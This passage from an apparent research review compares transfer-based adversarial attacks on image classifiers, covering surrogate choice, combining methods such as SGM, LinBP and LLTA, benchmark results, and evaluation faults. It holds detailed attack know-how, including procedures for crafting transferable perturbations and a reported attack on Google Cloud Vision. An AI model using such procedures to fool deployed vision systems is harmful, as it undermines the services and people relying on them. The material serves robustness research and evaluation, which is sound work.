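Every result in the first table uses a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but changing the surrogate can matter as much as changing the attack. In tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues at 16/255, plain PGD from a ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B 3.0% of the time, and OPS fooled it 65.0% of the time. Plain PGD from an adversarially trained Swin-B reached 71.4%. OPS also improved with a different surrogate, reaching 92.8% from an ordinary ConvNeXt-B.

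The robust Swin-B differs from the ResNet-50 in both architecture and training, so this test can't separate their effects. Other results show that sharing an architecture is not enough for attacks to transfer well. At 4/255, none of the seven attacks transferred more than 2.2% of the time from an ordinary ResNet-50 to an adversarially trained one, or more than 6.4% in the other direction.

When both the surrogate and the target were adversarially trained, the choice of attack hardly mattered on average. PGD transferred 5.8% of the time and OPS 5.9%, also at 4/255. The advantage of OPS in the 2026 benchmark may therefore not carry over to surrogates that already have smooth gradients. DIM's harmful effect on adversarially trained surrogates also suggests this.

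For TA-Bench, Li and colleagues ran the same model-agnostic combination on ten surrogates, and the targets' average accuracy ranged from 32.74% with ViT-B to 58.62% with Inception v3. This range is twice the gap between this combination and DRA on a ResNet-50. The targets differ slightly between surrogates, because each surrogate is left out of its own average.

The best surrogate also depends on the target. With SGM added to the combination, attacks from a ResNet-50 left VGG-19 at 2.72% accuracy, compared with 28.32% for attacks from ViT-B. The ResNet-50 attacks left the transformers at between 36.82% and 48.32% accuracy. Attacks from ViT-B performed more evenly across the targets and were slightly more effective on average.

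Three of the surrogates, ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B, share one architecture and differ only in their training. With Self-Ensemble, they reduced the accuracy of the nine main targets to 35.93%, 18.61% and 24.70% respectively, so training alone made a difference of up to 17 points. The table gives the accuracy of fifteen other target networks that Li and colleagues did not use to choose settings. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, and every row uses the same model-agnostic combination as its back-end.

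| Added method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | BEiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.13% | 48.85% | 42.27% |
| PNA | 44.36% | 37.73% | 41.19% |
| Self-Ensemble | 49.70% | 36.42% | 38.79% |
| NAA | 43.77% | 46.53% | 49.65% |
| FIA | 51.26% | 53.32% | 64.99% |

DeiT-B was the worst of the three surrogates with no added method but the best with PNA or Self-Ensemble. Self-Ensemble weakened the attack with ViT-B as the surrogate but greatly strengthened it with DeiT-B, so results from a single surrogate are weak evidence about a method in general.

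An attacker may not need a surrogate trained for the same task. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses only CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. Its attack, UnivIntruder, assumes the attacker knows the names of the target's classes but has neither the target's training data nor a network trained on that data. The attack produces a single perturbation that can be added to any image and aims to make the target predict a label the attacker has chosen.

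UnivIntruder adjusts a perturbation until it moves images through CLIP's feature space in the same direction as the change from the original class name to the target class name. It randomly rotates, resizes and partly covers the images during this optimisation. Comparing directions should cancel peculiarities of the photographs used, since these affect the image both before and after the perturbation.

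On ImageNet, with "hen" as the target label, UnivIntruder averaged a 69.7% success rate across seven families of networks. CLIP alone does not explain this result, because three earlier targeted attacks averaged between 9.4% and 28.2% when Xu, Dai and colleagues ran them with CLIP as the surrogate. The same attacks averaged between 40.6% and 66.9% with an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

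The effect of a surrogate can vary strongly by target. Changing CGNC's surrogate from ResNet-50 to CLIP cut its average success rate from 66.9% to 28.2% but raised its success rate against ViT from 27.5% to 60.7%. This version of CLIP processes images with a vision transformer, which probably accounts for the gain.

The default budget for UnivIntruder is 32/255, twice the 2026 benchmark's. On CIFAR-10, its success rate fell from 96.3% at that budget to 71.1% at 16/255. Ten surveyed volunteers with expertise in adversarial robustness found the perturbations at 32/255 largely noticeable. The attack requires less knowledge of the target than most others, but some of its success depends on perturbations that people can see.

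### Evaluation faults that inflate results

Many published success rates are higher than an attacker would get in practice because the tests skip the target's preprocessing. A typical ResNet-50 system resizes an image to 256 × 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 × 224, which discards about 23% of the area. Resizing also blends neighbouring pixels and can blur a finely tuned perturbation. Li and colleagues measured a small drop in success for I-FGSM, but they also saw drops with other attacks and surrogates. They suggest resizing images for the surrogate without cropping them, because an attacker can't copy an unknown pipeline.

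Another fault is testing images that can't be saved exactly in an ordinary image file, which stores pixel values as whole numbers, while attacks compute them with decimals. A single step of 1.6 levels takes a pixel from 120 to 121.6, which becomes 122 in a PNG file. Rounding changes a value by at most half a level, which is 3% of a 16-level budget but 12.5% of a 4-level one, so it should matter more with smaller budgets. JPEG compression can remove more of the perturbation because it discards fine detail. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend saving the images before testing them but don't measure how much this reduces the attack's success rate.

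They also warn about outdated weights. Newer versions of the standard ResNets, trained with stronger data augmentation, are more robust than the old ones. Attacks on "ResNet-50" in two papers may therefore target different versions of the network, and the older version is likely to be easier to fool.

A weak baseline makes a new method's gain look larger without changing its success rate. Baselines can be weak because of unequal computation, as with VT, IR and TAIG, or unequal access to surrogate models. Suya and colleagues give an example of unequal access from attacks that query the target. ODS-RGF, which also uses four surrogates, needed 1,242 queries on average, while the Square Attack, which uses none, needed 2,317. When Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same surrogates, by trying a transfer attack first and querying only for the images that failed, its average dropped to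 117 queries, far below that of ODS-RGF.

For methods such as Model Alignment that use a second network, a fair baseline would be an ensemble attack on both networks.

Stopping every attack after the same number of steps can also rank them misleadingly. In targeted attacks on DenseNet-201, Suya and colleagues found that momentum with DIM did slightly worse than a slower attack, SMI-FGSM, after 100 steps each. When each attack instead had 30 minutes per batch, momentum with DIM did better, because each of its steps took about half as long. Its success rate rose from below 20% at the usual 40 steps to nearly 80% when run long enough.

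Longer runs are not always better. In an untargeted attack on an adversarially trained Inception v3, success peaked at around ten steps even though the loss on the surrogates kept rising. Success on the surrogates is also a poor guide to when to stop, since attacks often fool all of them almost immediately, while success on the target is still low. Suya and colleagues recommend running each attack until its success on the target levels off and comparing attacks by running time. Researchers can measure success on the target in a test, but a real attacker can't and has to choose the number of steps in advance.

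## Combining the two kinds

An attacker can use both kinds of method at once because they change different parts of the same calculation. Transformations and update rules change the surrogate's input and how the attacker uses the resulting gradient. Model-modifying methods change how the gradient is computed from that input.

### The joined attack

The attacker first chooses or fine-tunes a surrogate, then makes any changes to its forward or backward pass. Write h(u) for the vector that the backward pass returns at an image u. On an unmodified surrogate, h(u) is the true gradient. Starting from the original image x₀ and a momentum total g₀ of zero, the attacker repeats these operations for T steps:

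1. Draw k random transformations and make the copies uᵢ = Tᵢ(xₜ).
2. Run each copy through the altered passes to get h(uᵢ).
3. Carry each result back through its transformation: gᵢ = Jᵢᵀ · h(uᵢ), where Jᵢ is the matrix of Tᵢ's derivatives.
4. Average the k results to get ḡ.
5. Update the momentum total: gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ḡ / ‖ḡ‖₁.
6. Step and clip: xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)).

This procedure is the ordinary momentum attack when it uses one untransformed copy and unaltered passes. SGM changes only the second operation, and DIM changes only the first and third. A few methods need more than one change. TIM blurs the gradient between the fourth and fifth operations, AWT updates the surrogate's weights at the start of each step, and ILA needs a direction from an earlier attack.

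The gains from two methods don't necessarily add up when both are used in this loop. Percentage points are a poor scale for checking this, because an attack that already succeeds 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points. The odds, which are the success rate divided by the failure rate, are a better scale. Doubling the odds raises a success rate of 10% to 18%, 50% to 67%, or 90% to 95%.

If a method multiplies the odds of success by about the same factor no matter which attack it is added to, the gains add on the log-odds scale. A smaller factor in combination suggests that the methods overlap, and a factor below 1 means that the added method lowers the success rate. This is only a rough guide, because it treats an average over very different targets as a single rate.

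### Adding SGM to other attacks

The largest study of such combinations is the extended work on SGM by Wang, Mo and colleagues. They tested 35 attacks with and without SGM on 5,000 images that all their surrogates classified correctly, using a perturbation budget of 16/255, ten steps and γ = 0.6.

SGM raised SIA's success rate from 57.24% to 72.44% with a ResNet-50 surrogate and SENet-154, another convolutional network, as the target. With a slightly robust ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it raised the rate from 75.16% to 83.47%. The averages below cover all ten targets (seven convolutional networks and three transformers). The table also includes MUP, which masks unimportant weights, as an alternative add-on to SGM.

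| Attack from ResNet-50 | Alone | With SGM | Change in odds | With MUP | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 47.3% | 56.6% | × 1.5 | 52.2% | × 1.2 |
| SIM | 38.2% | 53.2% | × 1.8 | 45.3% | × 1.3 |
| DIM | 49.6% | 62.1% | × 1.7 | 51.9% | × 1.1 |
| PGN | 43.3% | 56.7% | × 1.7 | 46.4% | × 1.1 |
| SIA | 55.0% | 64.2% | × 1.5 | 55.1% | × 1.0 |
| BSR | 70.1% | 79.0% | × 1.6 | 70.2% | × 1.0 |
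| Slightly robust surrogate | 73.3% | 81.6% | × 1.6 | 75.0% | × 1.1 |

SGM helps every attack in the table by a similar factor, so its gains mostly add to those of the other methods. MUP helps momentum and SIM but does almost nothing for SIA and BSR.

A likely reason is that MUP mainly adds variety, though the study does not test this explanation. MUP gives the attack a slightly different network at each step, but SIA and BSR already vary the input so much that a little more variety makes no difference. SGM instead changes how much each route through the network contributes to the gradient, which no input transformation does directly.

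Some of the baselines are weak. PGN scores below plain momentum in this study, although it beats momentum by 32 points in the 2026 benchmark, so SGM might add less to a well-tuned PGN. The result for plain PGD with SGM also looks wrong, because its 99.98% success rate against ResNet-152 is typical of an attack on the surrogate itself.

SGM helps little against adversarially trained targets. It raised SIA's success rate against one of them only from 22.26% to 23.68%, compared with a rise from 32.09% to 40.62% against the denoising defence HGD.

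Adding SGM helped some targeted attacks much more than others. The Logit attack maximises the raw score of the chosen label, while CFM mixes the features of clean images into the surrogate's hidden layers. In 300-step attacks from the ResNet-50, SGM raised average success from 35.2% to 53.3% for Logit, but only from 69.1% to 72.5% for CFM. The odds of success rose by a factor of 2.1 for Logit and 1.2 for CFM. CFM already modifies the model, so its effect may partly overlap with SGM's.

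### Two changes to the same gradient

Overlap between two methods is easier to see when both alter the backward pass. With ViT-B as the surrogate, Wang, Mo and colleagues found that adding SGM raised SIA's average success rate from 39.3% to 48.3%. The gains were smaller for TGR, which shrinks token gradients and removes extreme ones (19.2% to 21.0%), and for VDC, which adds connections for the gradient (15.2% to 17.5%).

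SGM and TGR probably overlap because both reduce the gradient through the MLP branch. TGR multiplies it by 0.25, and an SGM factor of 0.6 reduces that to 0.15. The branch contributes little either way, so the second reduction changes few signs in the gradient. Most of the remaining gain came from convolutional targets. Adding SGM raised TGR's success rate by 4.4 points against VGG-16 and by an average of 0.8 points against the three transformers.

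LinBP and SGM fit together better. LinBP ignores the ReLUs in a residual branch and rescales the result by α, and Guo and colleagues added SGM's decay factor to the same term:

1 + γ · α · W₁W₂.

LinBP therefore sets the direction of the branch's gradient, and γ sets its size relative to the skip connection. The table shows average success rates against five ImageNet networks, with a ResNet-50 surrogate and 300 steps for I-FGSM, SGM and LinBP. The budgets of 0.03 and 0.05 are about 8 and 13 colour levels.

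| Method on top of I-FGSM | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.18% | 38.64% |
| SGM | 32.03% | 52.12% |
| ILA | 40.98% | 67.76% |
| LinBP | 46.24% | 75.53% |
| LinBP and SGM | 52.04% | 78.88% |
| LinBP and ILA | 54.17% | 83.62% |
| All three | 57.64% | 84.72% |

At the smaller budget, SGM multiplies the odds by 1.7 on its own but by only 1.3 when added to LinBP, perhaps because LinBP's α already keeps the residual branches from outweighing the skip connections. The best decay factor may also differ when the two methods are combined. Guo and colleagues chose the best of nine values for SGM alone but report only 0.3 and 0.5 for the combination, with 0.5 doing slightly better.

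### Learning over transformations and decay factors together

Learning to Learn Transferable Attack (LLTA), by Fang and colleagues, combines DIM's resizing with an SGM that has a separate decay factor for each residual layer. It varies both at random and looks for a perturbation that works across the variations. Each step of the attack goes as follows:

1. Set every decay factor to 0.5, then adjust the factors to make the surrogate's input gradient smaller. This takes five rounds, each of which tries five random changes and favours those that shrink the gradient most.
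2. Create 30 tasks. Each one pairs a copy of the image, resized half of the time, with its own decay factors, which differ from the adjusted ones by up to 0.5. Put 20 tasks in a support set and 10 in a query set.
3. Average the gradients of a few support tasks, and take a trial step of the full budget ε in that direction.
4. Compute the gradients of the query tasks at the trial image.
5. Repeat the third and fourth operations five times, then move the real image using the sum of the average support and query gradients.

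The trial step tests a move on tasks that were not used to choose it. If the move works only on the support tasks, the query gradients will tend to correct it. Shrinking the gradient in the first operation is meant to make the surrogate behave more linearly, in line with Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of transfer.

With a ResNet-50 surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps, LLTA had an average success rate of 86.67% against eleven ordinary networks, compared with 79.36% for LinBP and 77.18% for SGM. LinBP and SGM used neither resizing nor momentum in that comparison. SGM reached 88.31% with both, and LLTA reached 92.24% with momentum added, so LLTA led SGM by about 4 points when both methods used resizing and momentum.

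That lead takes a lot of computation. Based on the algorithm, each step needs at least 80 gradient evaluations: about 25 to adjust the factors, 50 for the query tasks and at least 5 for the support tasks. SGM with DIM and momentum needs one per step. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that LLTA is slow, but they don't compare it with an SGM attack that averages gradients over 80 resized copies.

They also removed one part of LLTA at a time.

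| Version of LLTA | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.67% | 46.18% |
| No resizing | 84.32% | 42.28% |
| Decay factors varied around 0.5 without adjusting them first | 80.38% | 34.90% |
| No trial steps or query tasks | 74.43% | 28.58% |
| Adjusted decay factors, not varied | 71.07% | 38.35% |
| No decay factors | 57.95% | 28.48% |

The varied decay factors matter far more than the resizing. Without them, LLTA does worse than DIM alone, which averaged 70.35% against the same ordinary targets. Tasks that differ only in resizing may be too similar for the query set to test whether the attack generalizes, in which case the extra computation would only fit the attack more closely to the surrogate.

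Fang and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision with 100 images. LLTA removed the original top label from the service's answers for 42 of them, LinBP for 37 and SGM for 22. With so few images, the small gap between LLTA and LinBP is only weak evidence that LLTA works better.

In the same paper, adding DIM raised SGM's average success rate from 77.18% to 79.46% but lowered LinBP's from 79.36% to 61.45%, so combining two methods can make an attack weaker than one of them alone. Guo and colleagues, however, report that LinBP kept its lead over rival methods when DIM was the back-end.

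The number of steps may explain the disagreement, though neither group tested this. Fang and colleagues ran ten steps, while Guo and colleagues ran 300 in their main ImageNet tests. LinBP's gradient and DIM's resizing each introduce errors, and a short attack has few steps over which to average them out.

### A stronger back-end

Most papers add a new model-modifying method to I-FGSM or momentum, both of which are weak. Li and colleagues ran a harder test in TA-Bench by replacing I-FGSM with their best model-agnostic combination. At each step, this back-end makes one altered copy of the current image as follows:

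- It adds random noise of up to ε to each pixel value.
- It removes the perturbation from a random half of the image's patches.
- It resizes the image as DIM does, and shifts it by up to 3 pixels.

The attack then updates the image with PI-FGSM, a form of momentum with a look-ahead. It still uses one gradient evaluation per step. Li and colleagues retuned the main settings of several model-modifying methods for the new back-end instead of keeping values that suited I-FGSM.

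The table shows the target models' average accuracy under attacks crafted on a ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The last column covers fifteen networks that Li and colleagues did not use for tuning.

| Change to the surrogate | I-FGSM, nine main targets | Strong back-end, nine main targets | Strong back-end, fifteen other targets |
|---|---|---|---|
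| None | 87.79% | 35.70% | 52.38% |
| SGM | 72.56% | 31.97% | 49.87% |
| LGV | 74.84% | 31.82% | 50.79% |
| Bayesian fine-tuning | 63.40% | 27.09% | 47.13% |
| Slight adversarial training | 47.49% | 43.00% | 62.08% |
| DRA | 48.55% | 51.10% | 68.80% |

The strong back-end alone lowers the targets' accuracy by 52 points, more than any change to the surrogate does with I-FGSM. It also nearly reverses the ranking of the surrogates. The slightly robust surrogate and DRA are the best two with I-FGSM, but with the strong back-end they are worse than the unmodified surrogate. DRA's images are slightly less effective with the strong back-end than with I-FGSM.

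Bayesian fine-tuning and LGV still help. Both attack a different set of weights at each step, which seems to provide a benefit that noise, resizing and shifting do not. SGM still helps, but much less. It multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 with I-FGSM and by 1.2 with the strong back-end.

### The same method on other surrogates

With other surrogates, SGM can add more to a strong back-end than these results suggest. The table shows by how many points SGM and LinBP change the average accuracy of the fifteen other targets. A negative number means a stronger attack.

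| Surrogate | SGM, I-FGSM | SGM, strong back-end | LinBP, I-FGSM | LinBP, strong back-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −13.1 | −2.5 | −11.2 | +0.6 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | −10.7 | −15.9 | +1.7 | +38.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | −9.4 | −8.9 | +2.4 | −11.7 |
| ViT-B | −2.4 | −2.3 | +1.1 | +10.9 |
| Swin-B | −2.5 | −16.8 | +0.8 | +25.4 |

SGM helps on every surrogate with both back-ends. The strong back-end removes most of SGM's benefit on the ResNet-50 but makes it much larger on Swin-B. A paper that tested SGM only on a ResNet-50 would probably understate how well it combines with transformations.

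LinBP is much less predictable. With ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network, as the surrogate, adding LinBP to the strong back-end lowered the nine main targets' accuracy from 33.64% to 18.81%. With EfficientNetV2-M, it weakened the attack, raising accuracy from 52.98% to 90.10%. Li and colleagues chose the layer where LinBP starts separately for each surrogate, so an obviously bad choice of layer is an unlikely cause. They do not explain the difference.

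No one could have predicted the ConvNeXt result from tests with I-FGSM, where LinBP slightly weakened the attack. Two methods for transformers follow the same pattern. PNA blocks the gradient through the attention weights, and Self-Ensemble attacks the predictions from every block. The table shows the accuracy of the nine main targets with DeiT-B as the surrogate.

| Method | I-FGSM | Strong back-end |
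|---|---|---|
| None | 90.28% | 36.58% |
| PNA | 87.14% | 19.76% |
| Self-Ensemble | 89.18% | 18.61% |

With the strong back-end, Self-Ensemble gives the lowest average accuracy that Li and colleagues measured for any surrogate and method at this budget, though it looks almost useless with I-FGSM. It multiplies the odds of success by 1.1 with I-FGSM and by 2.5 with the strong back-end, so the larger gain is not just a result of starting from a higher success rate.

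One possible reason is that I-FGSM overfits whatever network it attacks, including a modified one. A better gradient then helps little, because the attack still ends up exploiting errors specific to the surrogate. The transformations make that less likely, so the better gradient can help. This is an inference from the pattern of results, and it does not fully explain them, since Self-Ensemble fails on ViT-B even though ViT-B has the same architecture as DeiT-B.

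### When gains add, overlap or cancel

The results fit the idea that gains tend to add when two methods correct different errors in the gradient, though none of these papers tests this directly. SGM changes the balance between routes through the network, SIA and BSR change the input image, and LGV and Bayesian fine-tuning vary the weights.

When two methods correct the same error, the second has less left to correct, so adding it helps less, even if it works well alone. For example, SGM and TGR both shrink the gradient through a transformer's branches, and MUP and SIA both add variety.

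Methods can cancel each other because each also introduces some error of its own. Without that error, adding a redundant method should do no harm. Resizing changes the direction of the gradient, and LinBP passes gradient through units that are firmly switched off. If one method has already removed the error that a second was meant to correct, the second adds only its own error.

Slightly robust surrogates are the best example. Jiang and Chen attribute DIM's harmful effect on adversarially trained surrogates to their smooth gradients, which leave little noise to cancel. This could also explain why such a surrogate benefits little from TA-Bench's back-end. Conflicts among the transformations may have a similar cause, since each added distortion moves the copy further from a natural image.

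An attacker can't rely on this account to choose a combination, because the same pair of methods can behave differently on different surrogates. It is safer to test the complete attack on a few other public networks, with and without each part. An attacker who tested each part alone with I-FGSM would have rejected LinBP on ConvNeXt-B and selected DRA on the ResNet-50, and both choices would have been mistakes with the strong back-end at 8/255.

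### Why DRA does well in one benchmark and badly in the other

DRA does poorly in this test but has an average success rate of 86.4% in the 2026 benchmark. Most of the gap comes from differences in budget, back-end and targets, though the two benchmarks also differ in number of steps.

The perturbation budget matters most. In Li and colleagues' TA-Bench tests with plain I-FGSM, DRA succeeded about 51% of the time at 8/255 and 87% at 16/255. When the budgets match, DRA therefore does about as well in TA-Bench as in the 2026 benchmark. The close match is partly luck, because the targets differ, but the two results do not conflict.

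The back-end determines what DRA has to beat. These are the target accuracies from a ResNet-50 at 16/255.

| Change to the surrogate | I-FGSM | Strong back-end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.99% | 15.30% |
| SGM | 49.48% | 12.57% |
| LGV | 52.81% | 10.93% |
| Slight adversarial training | 15.18% | 9.67% |
| DRA | 13.43% | 14.66% |

DRA hardly changes between the two columns, while the unmodified surrogate improves by more than 60 points and catches up to DRA. So even at 16/255, DRA adds almost nothing to a strong back-end. The 2026 benchmark doesn't show this because it doesn't run DRA with a strong back-end.

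The slightly robust surrogate, by contrast, makes the strong back-end worse at 8/255 but better at 16/255. A smooth surrogate's loss changes slowly, so an attack on it may need a larger perturbation before the target's prediction changes. If so, a small budget would weaken attacks from such a surrogate more than attacks from an ordinary one. This is also an inference, but it fits the SGM study, which used 16/255 and found that slightly robust surrogates combined well with SGM.

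The choice of targets also favours DRA in the 2026 benchmark, where five of the thirteen targets are defences, while TA-Bench's nine main targets include none. When Li and colleagues attacked three adversarially trained networks at 8/255 with the strong back-end, the networks' accuracy was 94.17% with the unmodified surrogate, 88.32% with DRA and 86.37% with the slightly robust surrogate. Fine-tuning therefore still helped against these targets, and the strong back-end lowered their accuracy under DRA from 91.35% to 88.32%.

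The effect of the number of steps on DRA is unknown. TA-Bench uses 100 steps and the 2026 benchmark uses ten, but neither varies the number while holding everything else fixed.

### Adding more surrogates

The joined attack extends easily to several surrogates. In the second operation, the attacker runs each copy through all M networks, so the average covers k · M gradients. Each network can have its own changes to the forward or backward pass.

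Wang, Mo and colleagues tested SGM on an ensemble of ResNet-50, DenseNet-201 and Inception v3, using γ = 0.8 instead of 0.6. The averages below leave out DenseNet-201 as a target because it was one of the surrogates. MFAA is a feature-level attack that combines several layers.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with SGM | Three surrogates | Three surrogates with SGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 51.7% | 61.4% | 79.7% | 83.7% |
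| MFAA | 60.0% | 67.8% | 59.2% | 81.9% |
| Slight adversarial training | 71.0% | 79.9% | 76.0% | 80.5% |

Adding two surrogates improves SIA far more than adding SGM does, but SGM still adds 4 points when combined with the extra surrogates. MFAA benefits from the extra surrogates only when SGM is also used. The paper's most striking example, a rise from 61.70% to 90.32% against SENet-154, comes from MFAA and is not typical.

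With slight adversarial training and SGM, the ensemble is barely better than the ResNet-50 alone. One likely reason is that Inception v3 is a weak member. Used alone with adversarial training, it averaged only 26.7% over all ten targets, and an equal average gives its gradients the same weight as those of stronger networks.

A simple model shows what an ensemble can achieve. Suppose that, for one pixel, each surrogate's gradient is a shared part s, which the target also has, plus an error of its own with variance σ². If the errors of any two surrogates have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error over M surrogates is

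σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ) / M).

The second term shrinks as M grows, but the first does not. Adding more networks therefore does not remove the errors that the surrogates share.

As an invented example, suppose s = 0.5, σ = 1, and the errors are normally distributed. A sign-based attack moves the pixel in the right direction whenever the average gradient is positive.

| Surrogates | Right direction, ρ = 0 | Right direction, ρ = 0.5 |
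|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 4 | 84% | 74% |
| 20 | 99% | 75% |

Four unrelated networks do better than twenty similar ones, which favours surrogates with different architectures and training over many versions of one network. This may also explain why, in the Ghost Networks tests, using ghosts of three separately trained ResNet-50s was only slightly better than using ghosts of one. The model leaves out differences in quality between surrogates, which can matter, as the Inception v3 result shows.

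The model may also explain why changing surrogates during the attack helps. The image changes only a little at each step, so a network tends to make similar errors from one step to the next, and momentum accumulates them. Drawing different networks at each step lets momentum average over the whole pool.

This fits the results of the Selective Ensemble Attack, which succeeded much more often when it drew four surrogates from a pool of 20 at each step than when it used the same four throughout. Both versions use four gradient evaluations per step, but the larger pool requires finding or training 16 more networks.
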